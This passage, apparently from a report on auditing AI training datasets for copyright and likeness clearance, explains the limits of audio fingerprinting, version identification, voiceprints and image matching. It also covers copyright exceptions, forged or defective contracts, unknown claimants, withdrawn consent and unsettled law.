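A detection company typically compares fingerprints, which work very well on clean copies but much less well on altered ones. In *Turning music identification into a neural forward pass*, Haseeb, Hammoudeh and Xia (2026) tested the open-source program Dejavu on five-second excerpts from 1,000 tracks. It identified 99.3% of clean excerpts, 56.9% of those with added background noise, and 15.7% of excerpts from live versions. A commercial service may do better, but Stability's team did not name the company or publish its error rates.

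An audit can also miss uncleared rights in cover versions. If a busker uploads a cover of "Tin Harbour" to Freesound under a Creative Commons licence, a fingerprint search will normally miss the two songwriters' uncleared composition.

Another kind of software, called version identification, looks for the same song in a different performance. Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions*, compared the two approaches:

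- **Finding the same recording.** The best fingerprinting model matched 97.4% of clean ten-second excerpts to the right track in a database of about 116,000. When the researchers altered the excerpts, mostly by changing their pitch or speed, the figure fell to 48.8%.
- **Finding other versions of a song.** The researchers scored each model on how highly it ranked the other versions, with 1 as a perfect score. The fingerprinting models scored 0.014 or less. The researchers' own version-identification model scored 0.69.

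An auditor looking for uncleared compositions should therefore run both kinds of software, but version identification needs longer excerpts. When the researchers shortened the segments their model compared from 20 seconds to 10, its score on a separate set of songs fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Neither test covered a sample like the one in "Tin Harbour", which lasts four seconds and has new singing over it.

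Neither fingerprinting nor version identification compares voices. If a singer imitates Bette Midler on a new recording of one of her songs, fingerprinting will not match it to her recording, and version identification will find the song but not the imitation. An auditor would need software that compares voices by creating voiceprints. The Illinois biometric law requires written consent to collect voiceprints, so checking for an imitation without that consent could violate a singer's biometric rights.

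Photographs are a little easier to match, but the software still misses many copies. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, set their programs to make at most one false match in ten million comparisons. At that setting, the best program found 75.5% of altered copies, and the best one licensed for commercial use found 65%.

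The strict setting is necessary because the number of false matches grows with the size of the database. An auditor who compared 10,000 pictures with a registry of 10 million would make 100 billion comparisons. Even at the strict setting, the auditor would have to review about 10,000 false matches by hand.

Text is easiest to search because a program can look for a lyric word for word. It would miss a translation, which also needs the songwriter's permission.

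### If training needs no permission

A low clearance rate does not show that a developer broke the law, because fair use or the European data-mining exception may excuse copying done without permission. An auditor should therefore record "relies on an exception" separately from "cleared".

Whether a copyright exception applies depends on facts that an audit collects. In Europe, nobody can check for opt-outs without a list of the rights holders. In the United States, how a developer obtained its copies can matter, as it did with Anthropic's pirated books. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training also considers how developers acquired the works, along with the purpose of the training, the controls on outputs and the effect on the market.

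The exceptions also don't cover likeness. If one of them excused every copy of the compositions, recordings and performances in the 10,000 songs, the number of songs with no missing permission would rise from about 4,500 to 6,000. The other 4,000 would still lack the singer's agreement to the use of their likeness, although a developer that only trains on the recordings may not need it.

### What an audit cannot settle

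An auditor can compare signatures and write to the people who signed, but a careful forgery can pass both checks. A genuine contract also transfers nothing if the person who signed it had no rights to give. The gap in Getty's title to its Brisbane cricket photographs was exposed only at trial, and an auditor who had seen the same documents might well have given them an A.

Unknown claimants are harder to deal with, because nobody can grade the evidence for a right that is missing from the list. The list for a song comes from its credits, its registrations and whatever the software recognises. An uncredited session guitarist appears in none of these, and neither does the owner of an obscure record that a producer sampled without saying so. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that no one has a claim, since most rights holders do not know which datasets contain their work.

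Permission can also end after the audit. The people in FHIBE can withdraw their consent at any time, and the researchers have promised to remove the pictures of anyone who does. An audit therefore needs a date, and a developer that trains on the data a year later needs to check again.

Some of the law is undecided, and documents cannot settle it. If it is unclear whether a general clause in a recording contract covers AI training, the auditor can at most record the wording and mark the right as dependent on a legal question.

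Sampling does not protect against this kind of uncertainty. The rule of three only puts an upper bound on the share of songs with a defect the auditor could have recognised at the time. If all 10,000 songs came from one label under the same contract wording, and a court later held that the wording does not cover training, every song would become uncleared at once, including the 300 that had passed.
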